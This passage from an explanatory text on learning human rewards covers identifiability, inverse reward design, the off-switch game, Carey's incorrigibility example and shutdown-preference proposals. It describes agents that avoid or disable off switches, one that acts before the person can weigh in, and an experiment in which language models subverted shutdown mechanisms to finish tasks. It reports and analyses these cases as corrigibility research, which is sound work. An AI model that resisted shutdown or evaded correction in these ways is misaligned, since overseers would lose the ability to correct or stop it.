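$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

The person now gains $\Phi(s)$ in each state but loses the discounted value of $\Phi$ for the next one. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for $\Phi$ at the starting state, which no action affects, so the person behaves exactly as before. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the converse, that two reward functions of the form $r(s,a)$ produce the same behaviour only if they differ in this way.

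All these functions give the data the same probability, so their relative weights in the posterior stay the same as in the prior. If the prior made one ten times as likely as another, it is still ten times as likely after a million observations.

This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it matters if the agent uses the reward function elsewhere. Suppose a person always prefers a sure reward of 1 to a bet on a fair coin. Heads and tails might both be worth 0 to the person, or heads might be worth 1,000 and tails −1,000. The bet's expected value is 0 in both cases. If a new coin lands heads 51% of the time, the bet is still worth 0 in the first case but 20 in the second.

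Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under all the standard models of choice, any change in the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the reward functions that fit the data as far apart as their measure of distance allows. A change in the discount factor can do the same, unless actions have no effect on the next state. These results allow any reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that happen to cancel. A prior against such coincidences would reduce the danger, but the behaviour gives no evidence against them.

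Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In Kang's example, a study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the researcher treats the cost of a new engine as known. All other rewards then follow from the behaviour. If the assumed cost is wrong, the recovered reward function still explains the old behaviour but may mispredict what the company would do in new conditions. Watching people in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a learned reward function transfers if the environments' transition tables are linearly independent, even when the data do not fully identify the function.

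### Wrong models of choice

People also make systematic mistakes that the exponential model does not describe. Suppose the person in the first example has reward function 1 but picks B ten times out of habit. With $\beta=0.1$, the agent then gives odds of about 390 to 1 against the true reward function. Further observations make the agent more confident because, as in Berk's theorem, the posterior moves toward whichever hypothesis predicts the behaviour best.

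Skalse and Abate work out which modelling errors a learner with unlimited data can tolerate. If the agent needs only an optimal policy, the exponential model is safe as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the agent needs a correct ranking of all policies, the model tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor.

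These are conditions for a guarantee, so an agent that violates them slightly won't necessarily fail badly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task, so a reward function close to the true one explains their behavior. The reward function learned from them transfers about as well as that nearby one. The result does not cover a person whose habits point to a very different reward function.

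It is also harder to infer a reward function from a person who is still learning. Somebody new to a town may try a bad restaurant to see what it is like, and an agent that assumes settled habits would conclude that the person enjoys bad food. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person is not exploring. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed fixed policies even when it modeled people as imperfect, and it tries to learn the reward function without that assumption.

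### Separating values from mistakes

The designer could let the agent learn how people choose at the same time as it learns what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour cannot settle both questions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Many pairs produce exactly the same policy:

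| Planner | Reward function | What an agent maximizing this function would do |
|---|---|---|
| The person's real planner | The person's real reward function | Help the person |
| Follows the same policy whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Copy the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Avoid whatever the person does |
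| The real planner with the sign of every reward reversed | The negative of the real reward function | The opposite of what the person wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every state, so more observations cannot rule out any pair of planning algorithm and reward function that fits this behavior.

Preferring simple explanations, as Solomonoff's prior does, does little to single out the real pair. Any program that describes a pair can also compute the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few extra instructions then turn that policy into the second, third or fourth pair, so none of these can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the last pair is about as simple as the real one. If the first and last pairs had equal weight, their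 reward functions would cancel in the agent's mean.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the real pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answers. A correct planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since some languages give the real pair the shortest description.

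People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation. A designer can build such assumptions into a prior over planners, but cannot tell from behaviour alone whether they are right.

### A written reward function as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function also gives the agent evidence about what they want. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks about lava, so the function has no penalty for it. If the robot takes the function literally, it drives through lava when that is the shortest way.

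Inverse reward design instead asks which true reward functions would have led the engineer to write this one. Let $\tilde M$ be the environment the engineer had in mind, $\tilde R$ the written function and $\tilde\pi$ the policy it produces there. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde R\,|\,R,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta V^{\tilde\pi}_R}$$

where $V^{\tilde\pi}_R$ is the value of that policy in $\tilde M$ under the true function $R$. Engineers are thus likely to write functions that work well in the environments they considered. Since the engineer's environment had no lava, a true function with a large penalty for lava explains the written one just as well as a function with no penalty. The robot's beliefs about lava stay exactly as they were in the prior.

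The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If the mean penalty for lava is zero, a robot that maximizes expected reward still drives across it, like the agent that crossed the unknown tile in the previous section. The paper therefore combines the method with risk-averse planning, and its robots avoided lava in tests where a robot that took its given reward function literally did not. A prior that assigned unfamiliar terrain a negative expected reward would have a similar effect.

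Computing the posterior exactly requires the agent to solve a planning problem for every reward function the engineer might have written. An approximation that needs less computation treats the written function as a set of demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under that function, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if it had observed an expert behave that way $\beta$ times. Both methods require the agent to know which environment the engineer had in mind. If it wrongly assumed that the engineer had considered lava, it would take the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe.

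### The off-switch game

So far the agent has only watched, but in an assistance game it acts in the same environment as a person, and the two share a reward function that only the person knows. The agent can therefore gain by letting the person correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which the agent can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

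Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of $7-6=1$. If the agent waits, a person who knows the true value allows the act only when it is good, so waiting is worth $0.7\times10=7$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the person is rational and knows the value of the act, and is strictly better if the agent also thinks the act could be either good or bad. The gain is the value of the information in the person's decision, so waiting would not help if the switch went off at random.

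The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident:

| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad acts. At a probability of 0.999, a penalty above 0.02 for asking also removes the agent's reason to wait. Acting without waiting can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

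Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not fix the problem. In simulations of the game, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more acts to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the agent could learn the value of the act in another way, it might disable the switch, learn the value, and then decide whether to act.

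The person may also know less than the agent. Suppose that deleting some files is worth 10 if a backup exists and −20 if not, and the person thinks there is a 60% chance of a backup. The person expects −2 and would stop the deletion. An agent that can see the backup gets 10 by deleting the files at once, but nothing by asking, unless the person takes the request as a sign that a backup exists. Garber and colleagues (2025) analysed such cases as a partially observable off-switch game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports their finding that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can reduce the agent's incentive to wait.

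Assistance games have also become practical in larger environments. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, helps people build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals they have. It plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed. The study did not test whether the agent would let people switch it off.

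### Carey's counterexample

The off-switch game theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) In its example, a number $\theta$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, describes what the person wants. The agent doesn't know $\theta$. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta=0$ and −50 if $\theta=1$. The person knows $\theta$ and recommends an action.

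With probability 0.9 the programmer enters this reward function correctly. With probability 0.1 the programmer makes a sign error, so that the agent believes the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$. The faulty agent then expects 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases the error occurs and $\theta=1$, which gives a reward of −50 and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the total is

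$$0.5\times2+0.45\times1-0.05\times50=-1.05$$

An off switch that the agent may ignore does not help. After the agent starts the risky action, the person can tell it to shut down, which gives a reward of 0, but the faulty agent still expects at least 2 from continuing. The order can change its belief about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ makes shutting down look better.

If the programmer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order, the person can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does something else. A correct agent then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an expected value of 0.9. This works only if the agent cannot avoid the situation in which the person can give the order. If the faulty agent can avoid it, it will, and the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, the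 correct agent also shuts down and produces nothing. If the reward only matches what the agent expects to lose by shutting down, the faulty agent still avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

The assumption that the agent has the correct posterior over the person's reward function fails here, because the faulty agent's hypothesis class contains only functions under which the risky action is good. Its prior therefore gives the true function zero probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct. One reply is that the designer should include the possibility of a sign error in the prior. This would work in Carey's example, where the agent believes that the person gives a random order less than 1% of the time. If the agent also gave a 1% probability to a sign error, a shutdown order would be strong enough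 evidence of one to make it obey.

Carey answers that the designer would have to anticipate every important error in this way, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable. Milli and colleagues proposed a more general check, in which the agent follows orders for a while and keeps deferring if its model predicts them badly. Carey shows that this check can also fail. If the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it predicts every order correctly and then carries out the bad one. An off switch is meant for cases where other precautions have failed, so Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the agent has no incentive to remove.

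### Shutdown designs that need no reward prior

Nayebi's design makes the agent defer without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, which reward, in order of priority, waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for not waiting. In a simplified version with only the first and last scores, waiting might score 1, not waiting −1, and the task anywhere from −20 to 20. A weight of more than 20 on the first score would then be enough.

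In the off-switch game, this agent waits even if it is 99.9% sure that the act is good and asking carries a large penalty. A sign error in the task reward would not change that, but one in the first score would. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits in a single round, which follows almost directly from rewarding it for waiting. Another theorem bounds the chance of a violation over many rounds, including for agents that create other agents, when the scores and the planning are only approximately right. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever violate these requirements after an attacker has modified it arbitrarily, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

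This agent would also defer to the toddler. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

Other proposals change the agent's preferences about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues summarize two theorems by Elliott Thornley. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley has proposed avoiding both by giving the agent incomplete preferences. If two outcomes had the same shutdown time, the agent would prefer the one with better results, but it would have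 no preference between shutting down early and late. Such an agent has no reason to accept worse results in order to delay shutdown. It might still disable the button if doing so didn't worsen its results, so the proposal also needs a rule for choosing between options that the agent cannot rank.

Benavoli and colleagues instead make the agent's preference depend on the instruction. If the person says "shut down", the agent prefers shutting down, and this preference takes absolute priority over the task. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers normally intend the system prompt to take precedence.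 Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this preference is easy to state but would be hard for an agent to learn from data about people's choices.
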